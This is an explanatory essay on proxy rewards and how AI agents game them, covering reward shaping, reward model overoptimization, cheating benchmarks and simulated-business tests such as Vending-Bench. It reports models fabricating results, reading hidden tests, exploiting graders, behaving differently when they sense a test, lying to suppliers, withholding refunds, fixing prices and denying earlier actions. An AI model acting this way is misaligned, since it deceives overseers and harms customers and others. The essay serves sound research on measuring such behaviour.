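Suppose an agent starts one step away from a checkpoint, and the finish is one step beyond the checkpoint. The agent gets 1 point each time it reaches the checkpoint and 3 points for finishing, which ends the run. The discount factor is 0.95, so a point earned one step later is worth 0.95 times as much.

An agent that goes straight to the finish earns 1 at the first step and 3 at the second, for a total of 1 + 0.95 × 3 = 3.85. An agent that steps back and forth for ever reaches the checkpoint every second step, and earns

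1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9025) ≈ 10.3.

Raising the prize for finishing above about 9.7 would solve this. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold rises to nearly 50, so the agents that give the most weight to distant rewards, which seem the best suited to long tasks, need the biggest prize. Short trials can also hide the problem. In a run of eight steps, the looping agent reaches the checkpoint four times and earns 3.5, less than the agent that finished at once. It overtakes that agent on the ninth step.

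The evaluator could award points for each checkpoint only once. That works for a race, but a shop owner wants some milestones reached repeatedly, such as clearing the queue of complaints. But if each cleared queue earns a point, an agent that packs orders carelessly will earn more points because it will have more queues to clear.

### Paying for position

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra payments leave the best behaviour unchanged. Their rule gives each state of the world a number Φ, called its potential, which can be a rough estimate of how promising that state is. Each move then earns an extra payment of

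F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a better state and pays when it moves back.

In the example, we can give the checkpoint a potential of 1 and the start and finish a potential of 0, and replace the checkpoint's flat reward with F.

| Move | Reward with the flat payment | Reward with F |
|---|---|---|
| Start to checkpoint | 1 | 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95 |
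| Checkpoint to start | 0 | 0.95 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Checkpoint to finish | 3 | 3 + 0.95 × 0 − 1 = 2 |

One trip round the loop is now worth 0.95 + 0.95 × (−1) = 0, and so is an endless series of trips. Finishing is worth 0.95 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.85, the same as the prize of 3 would be worth without the checkpoint.

The same thing happens in any environment. Over three steps, the extra payments add up to

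(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀.

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels (the sum "telescopes"). After N steps the total is γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). If the run never ends and the potentials stay bounded, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving only −Φ(first state), which the agent can't change.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward without this form may make a worse behaviour earn the most reward, unless the designer can assume more about the environment. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a simple check for the case without discounting, which is that the extra rewards around any closed loop must sum to zero. The bicycle agent's extra rewards failed this check because they were positive on the way towards the goal and zero on the way back.

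The rule still allows credit for milestones. In one experiment Klassen describes, an agent on a grid has to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential is minus the estimated number of steps remaining. If the trip takes about 50 steps, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. The agent gets useful feedback long before it reaches the goal, and can't earn more by wandering away and coming back.

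### What the agent holds at the cut-off date

That argument assumes the run never ends. If the run stops after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(last state) remains, and its value depends on the agent's final state.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent receives 109.5 at the first exit and 950 at the second. The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state a run ends, even if it ends only because time is up. The last step then subtracts any potential the agent has built up.

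This restores the ranking by the rewards that arrived before the cut-off date. For a game that is all anyone wants, but the shop's owner also cares about what comes after. The value of the agent's work is

earnings up to the cut-off + γᴺ × V(state at the cut-off),

where V is everything the shop will go on to earn from that state. The second part has the same form as Grześ's leftover term, so any way of scoring the final state amounts to an assumption about V. Setting it to zero makes the state of the shop irrelevant. Counting only the cash at the end treats two shops with the same cash as equally good, even if one has loyal customers and working equipment and the other doesn't. Klassen points out that the ideal potential would be the most an agent could still earn from each state. For the shop, that is close to the five-year result that the owner was trying to do without.

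An agent can exploit a wrong assumption about V by using up whatever the score leaves out. Suppose maintenance costs £500 a month, and each month the agent skips causes £800 of repairs four months later. In a six-month evaluation, skipping maintenance in month one or two loses money, because the repairs fall due before the evaluation ends. If the agent skips a later month, the repairs fall due after it ends. An agent that wants the highest final cash therefore maintains the shop for two months and then stops. Stopping adds £2,000 to its final cash, but the owner later pays £3,200 for repairs.

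Extending the evaluation to a year would only move the skipping to the last four months, although £2,000 would then be a smaller share of the year's earnings. If the owner keeps the date secret and ends the evaluation with the same probability each month, the agent gains by skipping maintenance whenever the repairs are likely enough to come after the evaluation ends. With these costs, the agent gains by skipping unless the evaluation lasts more than about nine months on average. A secret date that averages six months would therefore make things worse, because the agent would do well to skip maintenance every month.

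Goodwill is harder to price than repairs. Say one agent finishes with £30,000 and satisfied customers, and another with £34,000 after refusing every refund it could. The second ranks higher on cash. To check that ranking, the owner only needs to judge whether the lost goodwill is worth more than £4,000. Researchers can measure such cut-off effects in simulated games where several agents draw on a shared resource, which are discussed below with other simulated worlds.

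### Keeping the leftover on purpose

Recent methods for training agents on long tasks often deliberately keep the leftover term. If the potential were zero at the end of every run, all failed runs would again have the same total, which partial credit was meant to prevent.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) points out that simple counting can still score a failed run above a successful one. Suppose a worked solution to a maths problem passes through five points, the last of which is the answer. One attempt reaches the first four and then goes wrong. Another takes a different route and reaches only one of those four before getting the answer. Counting points gives the failed attempt 4 and the successful one 2. Progressive point matching treats a point as reached once the agent has reached everything that depends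 on it, so a correct answer earns all five.

In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) base partial credit on the checks that decide whether a task is complete. After each turn, the training program reruns the checks and rewards the agent for any increase in the fraction that pass, or penalises it for a decrease. The total reward for a run is half the fraction of checks passed at the end, plus 1 if the task succeeds, so a success scores 1.5 and a failure at most 0.5.

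Both papers prove that the best-scoring behaviour still finishes the task, provided that some behaviour is certain to finish it. That is a strong assumption for long, hard tasks. For example, a bold strategy might complete the task 20% of the time and otherwise pass no checks, while a cautious one never completes it but always passes 70% of them. Under ProCredit's score the bold strategy averages 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30 and the cautious one 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so training would favour the agent that never finishes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off for unsolvable tasks and call it the purpose of scoring partial completion. A user may even want this result when partial work is useful, as with 70 translated pages out of 100, but probably not when the product is a payroll system that passes 70% of its checks.

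The experiments suggest that partial credit helps where success is rare. Fu and colleagues trained a small model on artificial maths problems of adjustable length. It solved 68.4% of the shortest problems after training on success alone and 65.2% with point matching applied to segments of each attempt. For the longest problems, the figures were 9.1% and 19.1%. Ma and colleagues tested their method on AppWorld, a set of tasks across several simulated apps. Their smallest model completed 71.5% of the standard test tasks, compared with 66.3% for a standard method that rewards only success. Adding the final fraction of checks passed to each run's score, without crediting the turns that earned it, gave 65.4%, so the gain seems to come from crediting the turns where progress happened. These figures are persuasive because they measure finished tasks, which partial credit was supposed to produce,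 rather than partial credit itself.

When Ma and colleagues applied a discount factor of 0.95 to the credit for each turn, their largest model's success rate fell from 78.7% to 65.1%. With discounting, every additional turn reduces the credit for earlier ones, even if the task needs that turn. The trained agents took fewer turns and lost most on the harder tasks. Fu and colleagues found that a model trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens (units of text) later did better at 16,000 than one trained with a limit of 8,000. They suspect that the 8,000-token limit was just long enough to reward hasty guesses. Under the shorter limit, the model could never finish, so it could earn credit only for intermediate steps. If they are right, the limit affected what the model learned as well as how it scored.

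These methods need someone to supply the milestones or checks. *MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead infers milestones from a group of runs at the same task. If half the runs succeed, but three-quarters of the runs that reach a particular state succeed, that state becomes a candidate milestone. States that recur only in failed runs become traps. The method weights each candidate by how reliably it is associated with success or failure, because unweighted milestones gave noisy credit. A milestone found this way may still correlate with success without causing it, which is the weakness behind causal Goodhart.

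The paper also says that its rule is one-sided and lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping. An agent gains credit by approaching a milestone and loses none by moving away, which is the arrangement that made the bicycle go in circles. The penalty for traps offers some protection, since a state that failed runs keep revisiting is likely to become a trap. The method did well on its two benchmarks, household tasks and online shopping, but those results don't rule out a loop that earns credit on other tasks.

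### Milestones as a final score

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench avoids such loops by grading only once, at the end, so passing a milestone twice earns nothing extra. The grader inspects the files and programs the agent left, scores each subtask from 0 to 1, and takes a weighted average, usually with equal weights. The whole score is therefore a leftover term, and its weights are an assumption about what unfinished work is worth.

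That assumption affects the rankings. An agent that completes half its tasks and achieves nothing on the others has the same average credit as one that gets halfway through every task and finishes none. Li and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.74 between pass rate and average credit across the 17 models, which is high, but the two measures could still order many pairs of models differently.

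The gap is wider in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), an expanded version with 77 tasks and a three-hour limit. In thirty of the tasks, an agent must reproduce the behaviour of a scientific or engineering program from examples of its output. Pass-or-fail scores on these tasks average 0.221, while scores with partial credit average 0.653. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that pass-or-fail grading often labels hours of useful progress as total failure. The agents clearly make progress, but it is useful only if someone can finish the job from there, which the benchmark doesn't test. After the first hour, 181 runs gained more than 0.05 in credit, but only 38 went on to cross the pass mark.

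Partial credit can also replace the goal. In one task, the agent plays chess against an engine far stronger than any human, and its score depends on how long it survives before checkmate. Because a win is almost impossible, survival time may be the only way to distinguish between models. But an agent can survive longer by playing for delay, so a high score is weak evidence that it plays chess well.

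The grader for the second version also ran every 30 minutes, so Li and colleagues could see how an earlier cut-off would have changed the results. Of the solved tasks, 42% were solved after the first hour. The model Hunyuan hy4 came fourth after three hours but would have come ninth after one, largely because it takes over two minutes per step. But 65 runs would have scored more than 0.05 higher if measurement had stopped at 30 or 60 minutes. These were mostly in games and puzzles, where a later move can spoil earlier work.

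## Controlled experiments: the true objective is known

The theorems show that a proxy can fail, but not how often agents make one fail. To measure that, researchers build a case where they know the true objective. The shop's owner could train the agent on cash in a simulated town, where a program can work out how sound the shop is at any moment, and track both cash and soundness. An easier method is to leave a drawer of someone else's marked banknotes within the agent's reach. If marked notes turn up in the takings, the owner knows that part of the score is false, even without a way to measure soundness.

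### A model in place of people

Chatbot developers often train against a reward model, which has learned from people's choices to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Testing how far a developer can optimize against such a proxy would require collecting people's real preferences at every stage, which is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a paper from OpenAI, therefore replaced the people with a large reward model, the "gold" model, and treated its score as the true objective. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models trained on most of those labels served as the proxies.

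The researchers optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the model itself. With either method, the gold score could rise at first and then fall. Two formulas fitted the results well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

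Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, the starting score is 0, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so a distance d can be converted into a number of answers n. If the gold score peaks at d = 2, the best n is about 150. At an n of about 24 million, the result would be no better than a single unselected answer. The researchers chose their formula for the best-of-n gold score using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. They say the formula for reinforcement learning is probably wrong very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

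The fall in the gold score rules out, in these experiments, a simple model in which the proxy's errors are independent of the goal and both follow bell curves, because the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original version had only the same effect as stopping early, since at any given distance from the original, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, but beyond that, more data gave higher gold scores. A language model five times as large reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance as the smaller one, which the researchers had not expected.

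The gold model was itself a proxy, because OpenAI had trained it on people's choices. The experiment compares the small reward models only with this larger model, so it doesn't measure how much the larger model's scores differ from people's judgments. The amount of optimization that maximizes the gold score may already be more than the amount that gives human readers the best results.

### Planted shortcuts

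Current agents can look for ways around a grader, unlike the GPT-3 models in that experiment, and researchers now design experiments to detect this. The experimenter leaves a shortcut in the agent's workspace, such as a copy of the answers, and records whether the agent uses it. The cheating rate is the share of runs with a recorded cheat.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step work such as searching logs, rebuilding files and training small predictive models. A grader outside the workspace recomputed the right answer, and a separate program checked the agent's action log for cheating, so a run can be correct and still count as cheating. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy, but it made up plausible figures and submitted an empty file as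 the model. Its written reasoning described this as prioritizing a valid submission in the time available. In 72% of cheating episodes, the reasoning contained an explicit justification.

Thaman also linked tasks into chains of two to seven, where each task needs the output of earlier ones, as a proxy for longer work. The most common cheat was to skip steps, for example by inventing an intermediate result instead of doing the demanding work to produce it. In chains of five, the average cheating rate was 8.1% on the main tasks and 2.3% on a set of much smaller tasks, so length alone doesn't determine the rate.

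A higher cheating rate for chains than for single tasks wouldn't show that length makes agents more inclined to cheat. If each task carried an independent 1.7% chance of cheating, about 8% of five-task chains would contain at least one instance. The chains are also short compared with the shop. With 15 minutes allowed per task, seven tasks take less than two hours.

Thaman then removed the easiest opportunities to cheat, for example by taking away files that the agent didn't need. The cheating rate fell by 5.7 percentage points (87.7%), from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed tasks as successfully as before. The models hadn't changed, so the drop came from the changes to their workspace. On harder versions of the tasks, models that had almost never cheated did so more often. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses cheating only while they can still find an honest solution.

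Even a careful detector leaves some doubt about the true rate of cheating. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed cheats. But finding none in 50 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with missed cheats in nearly 6% of unflagged runs, which would almost double the average rate of about 6.5%. An agent that never finds a shortcut is also counted as honest, even if it would have used one.

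DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained mainly by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 started from the same base model but learned mainly from examples, and it cheated in only 0.6% of cases. This fits the idea that training on a score teaches a model to pursue the score, although the two models' training also differed in other ways.

### What a warning changes

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested how well it works to tell an agent not to cheat, using 89 command-line and coding tasks from an existing benchmark. It used the method of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which adds shortcuts that a program can monitor, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether an agent cheated. Each workspace had an extra folder containing the reference solution and the grader's tests, and any access to those files counted as cheating.

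The researchers ran five models without a warning and with each of four increasingly specific warnings: a general request to avoid unintended solutions, a hint that information might have leaked, an instruction not to open solutions or tests, and an instruction not to read that folder.

| Model | No warning | General request | Hint of a leak | No solutions or tests | Folder named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
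| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the general request the most realistic case, because an evaluator can't name a weakness that nobody has found yet. The general request roughly halved the rate for four of the models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8%, which could be chance because each figure comes from fewer than 90 runs. Naming the folder worked well for most models, but it protects only that folder. In one run, GLM-5.2's reasoning included a possible loophole in this rule, that a ban on reading the files might still allow it to run them.

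The figures for runs without a warning are harder to interpret. According to the paper, a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the note only explains what the files are for, so an agent that opened them broke no stated rule. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The monitor counts this the same as copying the solution without disclosing it, though an owner would care about the difference.

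The rates also leave out any cheating that doesn't involve the planted files, so Roth and colleagues call them a lower bound. With the general request, agents cheated more on harder tasks, and half of the first cheats came in the first quarter of the run. On a long job, an early cheat could affect everything the agent builds afterwards.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much cheating adds to a score, using 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary conditions the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. More than a third of the passes therefore involved cheating. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and in 3.4% of successful runs in another study. The audits covered different runs, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that an audit can also report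 a low rate because it missed some of the cheating.

The strictest warning in this study listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under a warning than without one. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test. A monitor that detected only web searches would therefore have overstated the warning's effect.

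### One model, several rates

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 models. It includes a cheating rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate is 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

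The scenarios cover more than fooling a grader. In one that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't easily train on them. It pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

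The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, but the order of the models with the lowest cheating rates is less certain. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, which suggests about 125 runs per model, so 0.8% would mean cheating in roughly one run. If the runs are independent, one cheat in 125 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have a rate of 4.1%, and Faisal gives the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8%.

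An average over scenarios can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 has a 4% cheating rate, and so does a model that cheats in one of every 25 runs of each scenario. The first model is a terrible choice if the owner's shop resembles the one bad scenario, though the second may still be tolerable.

Different tests can give very different cheating rates for the same model. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 30.7% of Roth and colleagues' tasks without a warning and, according to Faisal, in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs. Roth and colleagues also ran it and three other models on two older tests. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating, and all four models cheated in 78% to 100% of cases. On *EvilGenie* (2025), which uses programming tasks, none cheated in more than 2% of cases. The ranking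 of the four models also changed. GLM-5.2 cheated most often on Roth and colleagues' tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that modern agents "often cheat". That is true on only some of these tests, so a claim about how often an agent cheats needs to name the test, the prompt and what counted as a cheat.

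### Is a low cheating rate also a proxy?

The owner wants to know whether the agent will cheat in the shop, and the cheating rate in someone else's test is another proxy for that. Developers can optimise for a low rate by training models to avoid planted shortcuts or by releasing whichever version has the lowest rate.

The rate depends first on how clearly the evaluator states the rules. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's model Astra played chess under a prompt about measuring "your ability". A chess program was available in the workspace. Astra used it in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and did not mention the program in its final answers. Hoang then added a definition of the model's own ability as its own knowledge and reasoning. Astra did not use the program in any of the five games that followed.

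A change from 20 out of 20 to none out of five is very unlikely to be luck, even though five games is a small sample. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. If so, the original result shows an unclear question more than a tendency to cheat. Astra's silence about the chess program counts somewhat against this reading, because an honest player might be expected to mention it, but it doesn't prove that Astra thought it was breaking a rule. Either way, the practical lesson for the owner is to define the permitted methods before calling anything a cheat.

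Teammates also affect how often an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, some of which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt, 34% still cheated.

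The effect carried over to new problems with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. Vaid varied what the agents saw, so these differences are good evidence that exposure causes cheating. Testing one agent alone therefore doesn't show how often agents will cheat when fifty of them share a workspace.

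A low cheating rate may also reflect only how an agent behaves when it thinks someone is testing it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to the start of a task with a planted shortcut, telling the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the sentence added, the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

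peralice calls the result very tentative, since the work took only a couple of days. Because the runs were expensive, peralice tested only the change that had looked most revealing in earlier work. The shortcut was obvious but also unlike ordinary tasks. The post's original title called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid", and peralice changed it after a reader's comment, no longer sure that the description was true.

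If an agent does behave differently in tests, the error can be large. Suppose it cheats in 34% of runs it identifies as real work and 7% of runs it identifies as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured cheating rate is about 10%. If it mistakes 10% of real jobs for tests, its cheating rate in real work is about 31%. These figures are only illustrative. We don't know whether Fable 5.2 identified any of the runs without the extra sentence as possible tests. If it did, its cheating rate in the rest could be higher than 34%.

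cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's own evidence from Claude Mythos 5.2. This is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, but without some of its safeguards. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to look for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting that affect a real choice. It found strong signs in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic published little about how this changes behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether to adjust a measured cheating rate by one point or by thirty.

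A more favourable reading is that newer models really do cheat less. Even without the extra sentence, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 on peralice's task. On a benchmark that peralice helps to develop, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next lowest. In Gray Swan's figures, Anthropic's rate also fell, from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. The extra sentence may have worked partly as a warning, much like Roth and colleagues' general request, which lowered most models' rates. Taking more care after a warning doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is trying to deceive anyone.

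The improvement on planted shortcuts is probably real, but it may not extend to other kinds of cheating. peralice at first suspected that the graders had wrongly marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheats, but then found that the model had materially misreported the numbers its solutions used. peralice also gave it a programming task whose grader had accidental flaws, and Fable 5.2 exploited them. peralice's impression was that it lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. One task and one person's impression are weak evidence, but the flaws in the shop's grader are also likely to be accidental.

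## Simulated worlds: survival and resource counts

An agent can follow every rule and still run a shop badly, and the damage may take months to appear. Researchers study this in simulated businesses, where a program simulates the customers and suppliers, months pass in a few hours, and every order, price and payment can be inspected afterwards. They still have to choose what to count at the end, and most count money, survival or both.

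### A vending machine and $500

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave each agent a simulated vending machine, $500 and a fee of $2 a day. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices, and instructs a second agent that fills the machine and collects the cash. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The main score is

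net worth = cash in hand + cash still in the machine + unsold stock at its wholesale price.

Backlund and Petersson also report units sold and "days until sales stop", which is the number of days before the agent's sales dry up for good. These are some of their results:

| Agent | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Days until sales stop | Share of run until sales stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
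| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 | 80% |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 71 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 65 | 50% |

Each model had five runs and the human had one. The human was new to the game and played for five hours. The models are long out of date, but later benchmarks still use similar scores.

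Because a run ends after a certain number of messages, the table compares businesses that operated for different numbers of days. GPT-4o mini seems to have kept selling for longer than the human, but the human was still making sales when their run ended on day 67. o3-mini finished with $63 more than the human, but its runs lasted at least 86 days on average, so it gained less than $5 a day, while the human gained slightly more than $5.

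An agent that hardly trades can also outscore a more active one on net worth. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stocked the machine, because it thought an order had arrived when it hadn't. It declared the business closed after about 18 days, noticed that it was still being charged the $2 fee, and tried to contact the FBI. That run ended with a net worth of at least $476, more than GPT-4o's average after selling 258 units.

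The formula also values drinks that nobody will buy at the price the agent paid for them. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's run with the highest net worth, the agent kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage, so its net worth included more and more stock. Only one of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more cash than the original $500, and it wasn't the run with the highest net worth.

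Net worth and the length of time that sales continue do not measure whether customers will come back, whether suppliers trust the agent or whether it has broken the law. This hardly mattered in the first version, because the agents struggled to keep the machine stocked. Later agents were good enough to make money in ways a real business owner would want to know about.

### Unpaid refunds and invented quotes

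Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, followed the first test with Vending-Bench 2. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks, it simulates a full year with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the average bank balance over five runs. Unsold stock no longer counts toward the score, so an agent benefits from letting its shelves empty before the last day, much as the agent in the earlier maintenance example benefited from stopping repairs. The prompt tells the agent to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance" after one year.

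Andon Labs also reports how agents earned their money. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,017.59, according to Claude World, a website that summarises Andon Labs' report on the model. The website says the model got a 40% discount by telling a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, when it was also buying from competitors. It invented lower quotes from other suppliers. It also didn't pay customers' refunds, and its review of the year listed "Refund Avoidance" as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars.

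Each refund the agent withholds adds as much to its balance as an honest sale that earns the same profit. As with the earlier shop agent that refused refunds, lost goodwill lowers the balance only if the simulator deducts money for it before the year ends.

In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. A profile titled *Andon Labs* quotes the prompt from the Arena test of Claude Mythos Preview, which says that "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating". Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in Arena, and Inc. reproduces its message proposing prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Futurism adds that the model sent competitors to expensive suppliers and, several simulated months later, denied having done so.

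In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had given up most of the dishonest behaviour, apart from some price-fixing, and scored lower than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs attributes the lower score to poor memory. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so the software had to condense the agent's history more than twice as often. At a lower setting, Opus 4.8 scored much better, though still below Opus 4.7. The difference between the two models therefore doesn't show how much, if at all, honesty lowers an agent's score.

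Claude Fable 5 behaved badly and also scored lower than some other models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it lied to a supplier about a competing quote and was the only model to propose fixing prices in the Arena games. It finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in those games, and it scored below Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting in the single-agent test. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels.

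Claude Opus 5 has the highest score of these models. TechFeed reports a single-agent average of $11,181.87, the best on the leaderboard at the time. In a three-model Arena round, it finished second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across the Arena runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. It also reports that Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 over six runs.

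So a bank balance is almost no evidence of either good or bad conduct. These reports also don't separate the money an agent made by deception from the rest. Andon Labs could measure that amount by repeating the same simulated year with a program that pays every valid refund and blocks invented quotes, then comparing the balances.

One could fairly object that these runs are poor evidence of character, because the prompt tells the agent to do whatever it takes and the agent often knows that nobody is real. Honest people bluff in board games, and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". But in one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later considered a price-fixing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs warns against reading too much into one evaluation.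 The objection doesn't make the score more informative, since the balance is the same whether the agent is playing a game or would do this to real customers.

### A supermarket that stays open and loses money

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket that is close to the shop in the running example. The agent chooses from 96 products, each with five possible suppliers, and has room for 40 on the shelves. It begins with 30,000 in cash and pays 600 a day in rent. The products, prices and demand patterns come from real grocery records. Final net worth includes cash, stock and orders on their way.

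The table gives one run of at most 180 days per model, with each model's rank in brackets. The last row is an "oracle", a set of hand-written rules with access to simulator data. It shows what was possible with that data, so it isn't a fair competitor to the models.

| Agent | Days open | Units sold | Final net worth | Stockout days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 180 (1=) | 136,405 (2) | 24,351 (1) | 137 |
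| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 180 (1=) | 164,417 (1) | 10,121 (2) | 116 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 130 (3) | 86,214 (3) | 792 (5) | 62 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73 (4) | 23,521 (5) | −398 (6) | 52 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71 (5) | 35,622 (4) | 1,183 (3) | 48 |
| GLM-5.1 | 60 (6) | 7,016 (7) | −2,134 (7) | 14 |
| Grok-4.3 | 58 (7) | 11,305 (6) | 828 (4) | 24 |
| Oracle | 180 | 267,998 | 131,510 | 122 |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both kept the shop open to the end, so they would score the same on survival. DeepSeek sold 21% more units but finished with 42% of GPT-5.5's net worth. Both ended with less than the 30,000 they started with, while the oracle more than quadrupled that amount.

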